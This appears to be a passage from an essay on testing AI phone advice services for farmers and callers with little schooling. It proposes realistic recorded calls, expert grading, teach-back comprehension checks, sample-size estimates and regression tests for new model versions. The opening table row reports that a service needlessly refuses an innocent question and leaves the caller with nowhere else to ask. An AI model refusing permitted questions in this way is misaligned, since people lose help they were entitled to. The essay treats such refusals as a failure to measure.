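| The service refuses an innocent question | Acceptable, unless the testers count needless refusals | She has nowhere else to ask |

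To catch these, testers would have to change who asks the questions and what they grade. Callers with little schooling would ask about their own problems, in their own words and over an ordinary phone line, and the testers would record the calls with the callers' consent. Some calls should include signs of distress, which trained actors could supply. An agronomist or nurse who speaks the language would then grade the whole exchange, starting with what the caller said rather than the transcript.

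Testers need to check whether callers understand the reply as well as grade it, since a third of the AIEP farmers found the information hard to understand. Health workers use a method called teach-back, in which they ask the patient to explain in her own words what she will do. A tester could do the same after the call. If the service recommended 15 millilitres and the farmer says she will pour 50, the call has failed even though everything the service said was correct. The tester should put the same question to a second group who asked a neighbour or the shop instead, because an imperfect service can still be safer than the shopkeeper's guess.

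This would cost less than testing for weapons. If 300 varied calls produce no dangerous misunderstanding, the developers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Two reviewers who each spend ten minutes on a call would need 100 hours per language, a few weeks' work for one small team. But on a line like Jacaranda's, which receives 15,000 questions a day, a rate below 1% could still mean up to 150 dangerous misunderstandings daily. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 calls, so after launch most of the evidence would have to come from sampling real calls.

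The developers would also have to repeat the test for each new version of the model. A hotline that rents its model may receive one every few months, and a version that is better in English can be worse in the caller's language. The developers could keep a few hundred recorded calls, play them to each new version before switching, and have reviewers listen only to the replies that changed in substance. This can't show how a caller would have responded to a different reply, but it would reveal whether the new version misheard a dose or missed a cry for help that the old one caught.
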